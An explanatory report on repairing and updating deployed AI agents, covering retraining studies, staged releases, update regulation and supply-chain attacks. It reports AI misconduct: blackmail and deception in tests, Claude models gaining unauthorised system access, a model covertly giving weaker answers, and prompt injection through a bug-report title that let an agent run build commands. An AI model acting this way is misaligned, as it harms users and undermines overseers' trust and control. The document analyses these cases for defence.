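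Training on material less similar to the tests worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, and the model also did better on an older version of the company's broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

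Most of these experiments used small and medium-sized models from one company, so the percentages may not hold for other models. Anthropic was still cautious in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report more encouraging results. They had AI agents devise training methods to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to hidden instructions. The agents worked mostly on small open-weight models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. For all ten faults, the best method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.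 But each agent had to improve scores on three to five different tests at once. When an agent worked on only one, the improvement did not generalise, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found. Training on a broad target seems to matter more than aiming at a known fault.

Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. But it is hard to know whether a fault is narrow. The office agent's confusion over names might be an isolated fault, or it might be a sign of a general tendency to guess when it should ask. Before collecting any training data, the developer could find out by testing the agent on other ambiguous requests, such as ones involving two projects with similar titles.

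Training for one purpose can damage behaviour elsewhere. In the GPT-4o update, a reward for pleasing users contributed to the model's sycophancy. Chen and colleagues rejected some methods that made models safer but worse at general tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Developers can therefore often avoid this damage by checking for it. But these tests would not reveal every side effect. An office agent could pass all three kinds and still have become too cautious to pay an ordinary invoice.

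A correction that works on one version may also fail on the next. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents used earlier in their training. A developer that reuses corrective data on a new model therefore needs to repeat the tests.

### Matching the fault to the fix

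The right fix depends on the cause, and one incident can have several causes. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation of the tests would have prevented some of the break-ins, but it would not have corrected either fault in the models.

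Some of the most reliable repairs don't change the model. If the office agent's harness always stopped to ask when two contacts shared a name, the rule would hold every time, whereas the agent would follow the same rule in its prompt only most of the time.

| Kind of fault | Quick fix | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|
| It arrived with an update, and tests show that the previous version lacks it | Rollback | Correct the update and add a test for the fault before releasing it again |
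| A line in the system prompt causes it | Restore the old wording | Review every change that can alter the prompt, including changes to code |
| A tool or the surrounding software causes it, such as an address book that returns only the first match | Disable the tool or require approval | Repair the software |
| The model errs in a situation that is easy to describe, such as two contacts with the same name | New instruction | A rule in the harness |
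| Attackers misuse the agent in a recognisable way | Filter, limited to the tasks that carry the risk | Train the model against the technique and keep the filter |
| The model has a broad tendency that appears in many situations and in every version | Restrict tools and add a filter | Retrain on varied material and judge the result by tests that the training did not target |
| Nobody knows the cause yet | Interim restriction, or rollback if an earlier version passes the tests | Find the cause before choosing |

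## Releasing an update to the whole fleet

A fix that passes every test can still go wrong in real use. If the developer sends it to everyone at once, every user is exposed to the fault before anyone notices it. A staged release limits the damage, and it is fairly easy for a hosted agent because the developer decides which version handles each request.

### The steps of a staged release

Suppose the office agent's developer has a patch that ends both the misdirected files and the deleted folders. On its own servers, which handle 30 million tasks a day, it could release the patch as follows:

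1. Choose a test group, which engineers often call a canary. The developer's own staff might go first, then a random 1% of customers. Leaving out hospitals would protect them from a bad patch, but the test would then reveal little about how the patch works in hospitals.
2. Set stop conditions before the release begins, and have software halt the release if the agent meets one. The developer should compare the test group with customers on the old version during the same hours, because workloads change from day to day.
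3. Wait long enough for slow faults to appear. A crash shows up in minutes, but a fault in the monthly payroll run may take a month. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
4. Widen the release, for instance to 10% of customers and then to all of them, with the same checks at each stage.
5. Keep a tested way back. The old version should stay ready to run, and engineers should rehearse the return to it, including the repair of any stored memory that the new version has changed.

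The stop conditions have to measure the right thing. If 1% of tasks normally fail, a test group that handles 300,000 tasks a day has about 3,000 failures. Two such groups could differ by 150 through chance alone, so nobody would notice 30 extra failures in the total. Thirty invoices paid twice would be obvious in a count of double payments, but only if the developer had thought to count them. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group first, but judged the result partly by thumbs-up ratings.

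### What staging saves and what it costs

Suppose the patch introduces a bug that makes agents pay an invoice twice in one task out of every 10,000. At every stage, the developer needs one day to notice the bug and reverse the patch.

| How the developer releases the patch | Double payments |
|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 3,000 |
| To 1%, where the developer catches the fault | 30 |
| To 1% and then 10%, where the developer catches the fault | 330 |
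| To 1%, 10% and then 100%, where the developer finally catches it | 3,330 |

The last result is worse than sending the patch to everyone at once, so staging is useless if nobody looks at the results.

The table slightly overstates the benefit of small groups, because faults take longer to show up in them. If staff notice a problem only after 30 double payments, they would notice it within 15 minutes in the full fleet but only after a day in the 1% group. Staging prevents most of the double payments that follow while staff confirm the cause and reverse the patch, but not the first 30. If that work takes another day, the total is about 60 with staging and 3,030 without.

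A staged release usually misses rare faults. Running the update on 1% of the fleet for a day and then 10% for a day gives the developer 3.3 million tasks to examine. By the rule of three, that is enough to exclude only faults more common than about one in a million tasks. A fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks has a 72% chance of not appearing at either stage. The developer therefore has to keep watching for faults after the release is complete.

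Waiting also has a price, because customers without the patch still have the old faults. The cost of the delay is

*h* × [(1 − *s*₁)*t*₁ + (1 − *s*₂)*t*₂ + …]

where *h* is the daily harm that the patch would prevent, *s* the share of the fleet that has the patch at each stage, and *t* the length of the stage in days. On the earlier assumptions, the two faults do $300,000 of harm a day on the developer's servers. A day at 1% and a day at 10% therefore cost 1.89 × $300,000, or $567,000. If the developer has already required approval for risky deletions and attachments, the daily cost is only $39,000 and the delay costs about $74,000.

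If each double payment costs $200 to sort out, catching the fault in the 1% group instead of the whole fleet saves $594,000. With the approvals in place, staging is worthwhile if the patch has more than about an 11% chance of containing such a fault, compared with about 49% without the approvals.

But the developer can also shorten the stages for an urgent patch, which is usually better than skipping them. Two hours at 1% and two hours at 10% would cost about $47,000, even without the approvals. The test group would handle 25,000 tasks in its two hours, with a 92% chance of at least one double payment, and the 10% group would probably make about 25 more. Short stages work only if software checks the payments directly, since customers may take days to complain.

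### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with a faulty file that it had not released in stages. The file contained detection rules for Falcon, CrowdStrike's program that watches computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike updates Falcon both with new versions of the program and with small rule files like this one, which it classes as configuration data instead of code.

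CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs for a new type of rule. The company had added this type in February 2024 for attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The 12 automated test cases, a stress test and the first few real rules did not expose the mismatch, partly because they accepted any value for input 21, so the program never had to read it.

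On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value for input 21. The company's validation software passed the file because it also expected 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the program looked for a 21st value, read an invalid memory address and failed. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, its failure crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike reverted the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but did not restore most of those that had crashed. The crashed computers still had the file on their disks, and Windows loads CrowdStrike's driver early in start-up, so many crashed again before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a recovery mode and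 delete the file by hand, often after looking up the key to an encrypted disk. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm. If the company had started with 1% of the affected machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them and seen the problem almost immediately.

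CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a test group and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step and rolling the rules back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install the rules. The company also corrected the number of inputs, made the program check for missing ones, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

Since April 2025, Microsoft's partner programme has required security firms to release updates gradually and monitor the results. A Windows feature called quick machine recovery, introduced later that year, can download a repair to a computer that fails to start. Microsoft has also been building a way for security programs to run outside the kernel, where a similar error would be less likely to crash the machine.

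An agent's developer could make CrowdStrike's mistake by staging the release of new model weights but not of new system prompts. A few lines of text were enough to make Grok post antisemitic messages. Whether a change needs a staged release should depend on how it could affect the agent's behaviour, not on whether engineers call it code. Rollback should also work when the update has broken the product. For the office agent's client software, a small separate program could restore the previous version even if the main app doesn't start.

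### Rules for vehicle updates

Europe, Japan and many other places approve each type of vehicle before sale, so a later update could turn an approved car into one that no authority has checked. UN Regulation 156 (2021) addresses this mainly by regulating how carmakers manage updates. It has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to itemis, a software company.

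The carmaker must have a software update management system, which is a documented process for preparing, testing and delivering updates. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check the system again at any time and withdraw the certificate.

For each update, the carmaker records the purpose, the target vehicles and whether the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software. It must also assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If so, the carmaker may need to extend the approval or get a new one.

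Many carmakers use an identifier called an RXSWIN to link a car's software to its approvals. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so steering software and braking software can have separate identifiers. An inspector can read them through the car's diagnostic port. The carmaker keeps a register of the software versions for each identifier, with checksums that show whether anyone has altered the files.

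Users must be able to find out before an update what it is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it succeeded. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. That rule would not clearly cover a failure like CrowdStrike's, because the faulty file installed correctly and then crashed the machine.

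China's *General Technical Requirements for Software Update of Vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024) has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. The UN regulation influenced it, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*. The two have similar rules on records and failed updates, but China's also requires the user to confirm each over-the-air update before the car installs it.

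China also controls more closely what an update may change. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a notice that divides updates into four classes, which the law firm CMS sets out in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*:

| Type of update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| No change to the main technical parameters | File a record, then release it |
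| A change to the main technical parameters | Get a permit for the change and file a record first |
| A change to autonomous driving functions | Get a permit under the rules for approving vehicles |
| The repair of a defect | Follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective vehicles |

The market regulator reviews the filings to prevent carmakers from using updates to hide defects. Its draft rules of August 2025 explicitly banned this, along with updates that a carmaker had not filed or had not fully tested (Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*). Concealment is a danger because an update can remove a fault before an investigator can reproduce it. China had 13 over-the-air recalls in 2025, covering 1.756 million vehicles (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

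On 27 August 2026, four Chinese ministries began a year of inspections with a stricter rule that bars carmakers from using updates to change a vehicle's technical parameters after test samples are sealed. Without this rule, a carmaker could submit one configuration for approval and deliver another. According to The Next Web's *A rethink for China’s carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026), offenders risk being publicly named, suspended from the official product catalogue and banned from filing new models.

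### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can also authorise changes to medical devices in advance. Manufacturers normally need to submit a new application for a significant change to an authorised device, a requirement poorly suited to AI software that they keep retraining. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

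For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as its accuracy stays above an agreed level. That permission would not allow the maker to turn the program into a tumour detector.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, though its rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. If the provider specified a change during the original assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification and so does not require a new assessment.

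An equivalent for general agents could combine these approaches:

| Requirement | Model for it | What it would mean for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| A certified update process | UN Regulation 156 | An auditor regularly checks that the developer stages its releases, keeps records and can return to the old version |
| An identifier for the whole agent | UN Regulation 156 | The number changes whenever the weights, prompt, classifiers, harness or tools change |
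| A plan for routine changes | FDA | The developer may edit the prompt if the agent passes agreed tests, but needs a review before letting it make larger payments |
| A declaration of repairs | China | Each filing states whether the update corrects a safety fault |
| Safe failure | UN Regulation 156 and China | The old version returns if the new one fails to install or fails soon afterwards |

The FDA's method would be the hardest to transfer. Testing a stroke detector's accuracy covers most of what matters because the detector has only one job. The office agent does thousands, and a new instruction about contacts could change how it handles invoices. An approved plan would therefore need staged release and stop conditions as well as tests.

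China's rules would also need changes. Developers may alter an agent several times a week, so filing would have to be largely automatic. Halting sales would be reasonable only for a severe fault. A regulator would need to define "severe" in advance, since a developer that had to stop selling whenever it admitted a defect would have a strong reason not to admit any.

### Version pinning and forced updates

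Version pinning lets a customer stay on a chosen version of a model or agent. A bank that has spent a month testing the office agent has good reason to pin it, because the results may not hold for the next version. But pinning may cover less than the customer expects. Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon program, and their computers crashed too, because the setting did not apply to rule files. Similarly, pinning a model's weights does not protect a customer from changes to classifiers or bugs in the surrounding software.

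Pinning also keeps old faults in use. If customers with 5% of the tasks on the developer's servers refused the patch, their agents would keep misdirecting three files every two days. The customers might accept this risk, but the people whose files went to strangers would have no say. China's confirmation rule has the same weakness, because a driver who never confirms a repair also endangers other people on the road.

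The developer therefore has a strong case for forcing a repair that protects outsiders, but a much weaker one for forcing new features. Customers may reject repairs if the two always come together. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. An agent's developer could do the same now and let customers pin everything except safety repairs. Customers would still need notice, ideally with time to test the repair on their own work. In an emergency, they might get the notice only as the repair arrives.

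### Silent limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden restriction. If a user asked for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, Fable could give a deliberately weaker answer without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, its main safety document. When restrictions on cybersecurity or biology applied, users saw a notice that a less powerful model had taken over.

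Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Secrecy could plausibly make such a limit harder to evade, because someone who gets a mediocre answer instead of a refusal may give up rather than reword the request until it works.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

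The next day, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests would openly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The change addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about unequal access.

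The reversal was right, even though the share of traffic was small. On the office agent's fleet, 0.03% would be 12,000 tasks a day. Classifiers make mistakes, and a user wrongly restricted by a hidden limit can't appeal or take the work elsewhere, and may rely on the poor answer. Hidden limits also make faults harder to find, because a customer who reports bad work can't tell a defect from a deliberate restriction.

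### Quiet security patches

Developers have a better reason for secrecy when they repair a security flaw, but only until the patch is fully released. Suppose a specially worded email can make the office agent forward confidential files. If the developer explained the flaw on the day it began a staged release, attackers could use the trick against the 99% of customers who did not yet have the patch.

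Keeping a flaw secret offers less protection when customers download the software. Attackers can compare the old and new files to find out what changed, while customers who don't know about the flaw may put off the update. In April 2021 Microsoft fixed two serious flaws in its Exchange email server but left them out of that month's security notices, which it later said was an accident. It disclosed the flaws in July, and in August attackers began breaking into servers that still lacked the April update. Some administrators might have ignored a notice too, but they would have known the update was urgent.

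If the developer never discloses the problem, customers also won't know to look for past harm. A company that never hears about the malicious email has no reason to check whether its agent forwarded any files, and the developer avoids questions about how long it knew.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the details private for a fixed period but tell customers immediately if they need to install something. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a firm 90 days to repair a flaw. If the firm meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the repair. The office agent's developer could publish sooner if every copy ran on the developer's servers. But customers who run downloaded copies need time to install the repair, and the developer would have to weigh that against everyone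 else's need to check for stolen files.

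## Protecting the update channel from attackers

The update channel consists of the servers, keys and software that deliver changes to deployed agents. A developer can use it to repair every copy of an agent within hours, so an attacker who takes it over can corrupt every copy just as quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update was an accident, and the crashes it caused were obvious. An attacker would usually try to keep the machines running, which would make the attack harder to notice.

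In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software or updates they trust. Agents are attractive targets because they already have permission to read mail, run code or pay bills. If an attacker changed the office agent's system prompt to include an instruction to copy every contract to an outside address, the agent could do so with the access its customers had given it.

### SolarWinds

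Companies and governments use Orion, a program made by SolarWinds, to monitor their networks. In 2020 intruders hid their own code in Orion's official updates. They planted a tool in the automated build system, which turns source code into a finished program, and the tool inserted their code during the build. According to SolarWinds, they did not alter the source code itself.

SolarWinds then signed the program as usual. A digital signature lets a customer's computer check that a file came from whoever holds the secret signing key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The signature was genuine, but the program already contained the intruders' code when SolarWinds signed it.

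The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before they tested the method in October 2019. The infected updates went out between March and June 2020, and nobody noticed for almost nine months, iTnews reported in *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised*. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the attack in December. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer who tested the update for a few days would probably have seen nothing wrong.

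SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. Up to 18,000 had downloaded an infected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access. Among the rest, the intruders seem to have picked a few targets worth spying on, but attackers who wanted to cause damage could have hit thousands.

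The FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA described the SolarWinds intruders as "likely Russian in origin" in their *Joint Statement* (2021). The United States later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as SecurityWeek reported. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results.

### Attacks on agents and their components

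In July 2025 an attacker used an overly permissive access token to add code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that runs inside a popular editor. The code was meant to make the agent delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The code reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and told customers to install 1.85.0.

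The attack on Cline, another coding agent, began with an AI model that its developers had set up to sort bug reports. The model could run commands on the project's build servers, and anyone could file a report, so an attacker could hide instructions for the model in a report's title. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until Khan published it on 9 February, when it removed the vulnerable software within 30 minutes. It then deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), and the page it used to check this did not list the exposed token.

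On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The release also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated AI agent. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) says the release was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that users downloaded it about 4,000 times. The attacker could have used the same token to publish much more harmful code.

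LiteLLM is a library that many agents use to call models from different companies. Its release system ran Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised, and this seems to be how they got in. On 24 March 2026 they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. These versions stole passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them.

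LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI also published a timeline of the reports it received. People noticed the attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines, according to the security firm Trend Micro, so better-written malware might have lasted much longer.

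LiteLLM stopped all releases, replaced its credentials, hired Google's Mandiant to investigate, and compared its earlier releases with the source code. It resumed releases on 30 March with a new release system. Customers who used its official container image were safe because the image pins the version of each component.

Some malware spreads without further work by the attacker. It steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to poison every package they give access to, and those packages then steal more credentials (Trent, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, 2026). On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of web development tools, in six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). The wider campaign hit more than 170 packages, including some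 from the model developer Mistral AI, according to Uganda's computer emergency response team, CERT.UG. In August, another worm infected more than 1,300 packages (TechRadar, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*).

*Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that a variant of the worm found in October searched for the configuration files of Anthropic's Claude. It also deleted the user's home directory if anyone revoked the GitHub tokens it had stolen. Responders normally revoke stolen credentials before cleaning up, but here they would have to remove the malware first.

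### OpenAI's signing keys

These attacks reached OpenAI's signing keys twice in six weeks. On 31 March 2026, attackers poisoned Axios, a JavaScript library. Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach* reports that the first infection came 89 seconds after the poisoned version was published. OpenAI's system for signing its Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, downloaded and ran that version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not obtain the signing certificate, but the company replaced it anyway.

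OpenAI sped up the introduction of a setting that blocks newly published packages, but was still rolling it out in stages when the TanStack attack infected two employees' computers that did not yet have it. Those employees had access to signing keys for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The company found no altered software and no misuse of the keys.

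Both times, OpenAI gave Mac users about a month to update before it revoked the old certificate, because revoking it could stop older versions of the apps from opening. Meanwhile, it arranged for Macs to block by default any new software signed with that certificate. Replacing a stolen key can be almost as slow as a recall, because the replacement also has to reach the whole fleet.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

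A signature protects users from an attacker who controls only the download server. It does not help if the attacker also has the signing key. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems, limits what each stolen key can do. Under its principles, trust expires unless someone renews it, and each party can approve only the files assigned to it. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* sets out four roles:

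- Root names the keys for the other roles and how many signatures each role needs.
- Targets lists the approved files, with a digital fingerprint of each.
- Snapshot records which lists belong together, so an attacker cannot mix old and new ones.
- Timestamp confirms what is current. It expires quickly, so a device can tell if someone is holding back updates.

The timestamp key has to stay online, which makes it easier to steal, but a thief could not use it to approve a new file. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular confirmations signed with this key "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because they address a narrow threat. They seem more useful for agents than for most software, since an attacker who can block a safety patch can keep the fleet running with the fault.

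TUF also protects against forced downgrades, in which an attacker offers an old but genuine version with a known security hole. The old version's signature is still valid, so the device must refuse anything older than what it has. This can block an emergency rollback, but the developer can release the old software again under a higher version number, with new signatures.

Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles. Carmakers want to choose the right software for each car at short notice, which requires online keys, but offline keys are much harder to steal because, as the chipmaker Renesas points out, doing so normally requires physical access. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes a solution with two repositories. The image repository uses offline keys to sign a list of all valid software. The director repository uses online keys to tell each car what to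 install, and the car accepts only software that both repositories have approved.

The office agent's developer could arrange its releases the same way. An online service would choose which customers get the patch at each stage of the release, and the developer would sign every approved set of weights, prompts and classifiers with offline keys. An attacker who took over the online service could then send customers the wrong approved version but could not sign a new prompt. For hosted copies, the developer's servers would have to check the signatures before loading a new prompt or model. This check might have stopped the unauthorised edits that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in 2025.

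### A rule that needs three of five keyholders

Suppose the developer gives five employees one signing key each, and the fleet accepts an update only if three of them have signed it. An attacker must steal three keys or deceive three people. If each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

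The rule also makes an emergency patch slower. Suppose the developer has a 70% chance of reaching each keyholder within an hour at night. The table compares different thresholds:

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys in a year | Chance of reaching enough keyholders within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 53% |
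| 5 | 0.00003% | 17% |

If any one of the five key holders can sign an update alone, the system is less secure than it would be with a single key, because an attacker has five chances to get one. Requiring three signatures cuts the risk of an attacker signing an update to about one in 860, but on one night in six the developer would not get all three within an hour. An hour's delay on the developer's servers costs about $12,500 for the office agent's ordinary faults and $12.5 million for the rare fault that could do $10 billion of damage.

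A sensible compromise is to let one keyholder impose a temporary restriction, such as turning off the delete function, while still requiring three signatures for new software. A thief with one key could then interrupt the service but not change what the agents do. Three keyholders could also sign a simple fallback version of the software in advance.

The theft figures are too low if the keys share a weakness. A 1% chance that a single poisoned package steals all five keys from similar laptops would raise the total risk from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The keyholders should therefore use separate hardware and keep the keys off their everyday computers. They also need a way to check what they are signing, since three honest keyholders could easily have signed the infected program at SolarWinds.

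### Checking what is in a release

Keyholders can check a build if it is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces an identical file. Two people can build the code on separate machines and compare the results. This would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, since the intruders' code was not in the source, but it would not have caught the Amazon Q attack, in which the source contained the malicious addition.

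The method works for an agent's harness and client software, but barely for its weights, because retraining a large model is very expensive and rarely produces exactly the same weights. A developer can confirm that the weights in use match the file its testers approved, but cannot rule out that someone tampered with the training data.

Public logs make secret releases harder. The developer records every release in a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit undetected, and devices reject any release that is missing from it. An attacker then cannot send a special version to one customer without it appearing in the log. The developer can set an alert for releases it did not make, but the log only helps if someone monitors it.

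Many packages also carry provenance, a signed record of where and how they were built. The security firm StepSecurity noticed that Cline's legitimate releases had provenance but version 2.3.0 did not, so an automatic check could have blocked that release. But the TanStack attackers took over the project's release system, and their packages had valid provenance. In August, all ten malicious versions of another package also had valid provenance (Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026)).

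After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI advised projects to adopt trusted publishing, in which a release system requests a short-lived token each time it publishes instead of using a long-lived one. This makes a stolen token much less useful. But *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported in October that a flaw in npm's version had exposed more than 1,500 packages to attack.

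A software bill of materials lists every component of a program and its version. It speeds up the response to an attack but doesn't prevent one. In March 2026 many companies had to find out whether they were running LiteLLM, because other agent software can install it without the user asking. For an agent, the list should also include the weights, system prompt, classifiers and tools, with a fingerprint of each. It should include settings files too, because in June 2026 a worm planted itself in the settings of several coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and could run as soon as a developer opened an infected folder (SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*).

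The next table estimates what four defences would have done in five of these attacks, assuming customers' software enforced each check. None of the attacks relied on a forced downgrade.

| Attack | One signing key in the release system | Three of five keyholders | Comparing independent builds | Waiting three days to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No, the firm signed the infected program | Only if they compared builds | Yes | No, it stayed hidden for months |
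| Amazon Q | No, the normal release included the code | Only if they read the changes | No, the code was in the source | Probably not, the release was out for several days |
| Cline | Yes, if the attacker had only the publishing token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM | Yes, if the attacker had only the publishing credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TanStack | No, the attackers used the release system | Yes, if nobody approved the sudden releases | Probably | Yes |

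### Whether to install updates at once

Automatic updates can spread a malicious release as quickly as a security fix. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version each time, which helps explain the 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours.

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore packages until they have been public for a few days. This gives researchers time to examine a new release and the registry time to remove a bad one. It would have kept the poisoned TanStack packages off the two OpenAI computers.

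Waiting also delays urgent repairs, as a staged release does. On the earlier assumptions, the office agent's two faults do $20,000 of harm a day on customers' own machines, so waiting three days for the patch costs $60,000. If a poisoned release would do $50 million of damage on those machines and three days would be enough to catch it, waiting is worthwhile when more than about one release in 830 is poisoned. For an update that only adds features, waiting costs almost nothing.

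Some update tools, including Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the delay for security fixes by default, according to PyPI. An attacker will try to pass off a poisoned release as an urgent fix, so the exception should depend on an independent record of the flaw, never on the release's own description. The office agent's developer could also require a fourth keyholder's signature on any patch that skips the wait. Getting that signature may take several hours, but that is still much faster than waiting three days.

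Delays also work less well if everyone waits and nobody checks the new version in the meantime. Users noticed the problem with LiteLLM's poisoned version after they had installed it and their machines were crashing. Security firms scan many new packages before anyone reports harm, so a delay would probably still prevent most of the damage from similar attacks even if everyone adopted it. But a scanner that reads code may find nothing suspicious in a new system prompt or a file of weights. For those, somebody has to run the new version in an isolated test environment during the delay and watch what the agent does.

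## Reaching copies the developer does not control

A genuine, well-tested patch repairs only the copies that receive it. When the office agent's developer corrects the version on its own servers, a quarter of the fleet's tasks still run on the old version. Someone else has to patch the copies running those tasks, and that person may not know that the agent has a fault or even which model it contains.

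### Who holds the other copies

| Type of copy | Why the developer's fix may miss it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The customer has chosen to stay on the old version | Force safety repairs on hosted copies and set an end date for old versions |
| Cloud firm's service | The cloud firm installs new versions on its own schedule | Agree deadlines for safety patches in advance, or ask the cloud firm to suspend the old version |
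| Another company's product | The integrator built in an old version, and its customers may not know | Warn the integrator and require it to pass the warning on |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Someone has trained the model further, so the corrected weights cannot simply replace theirs | Publish the corrective training data and a test for the fault |
| Self-hosted agent | The user has to install the update | Show a warning inside the program and turn on automatic updates by default |
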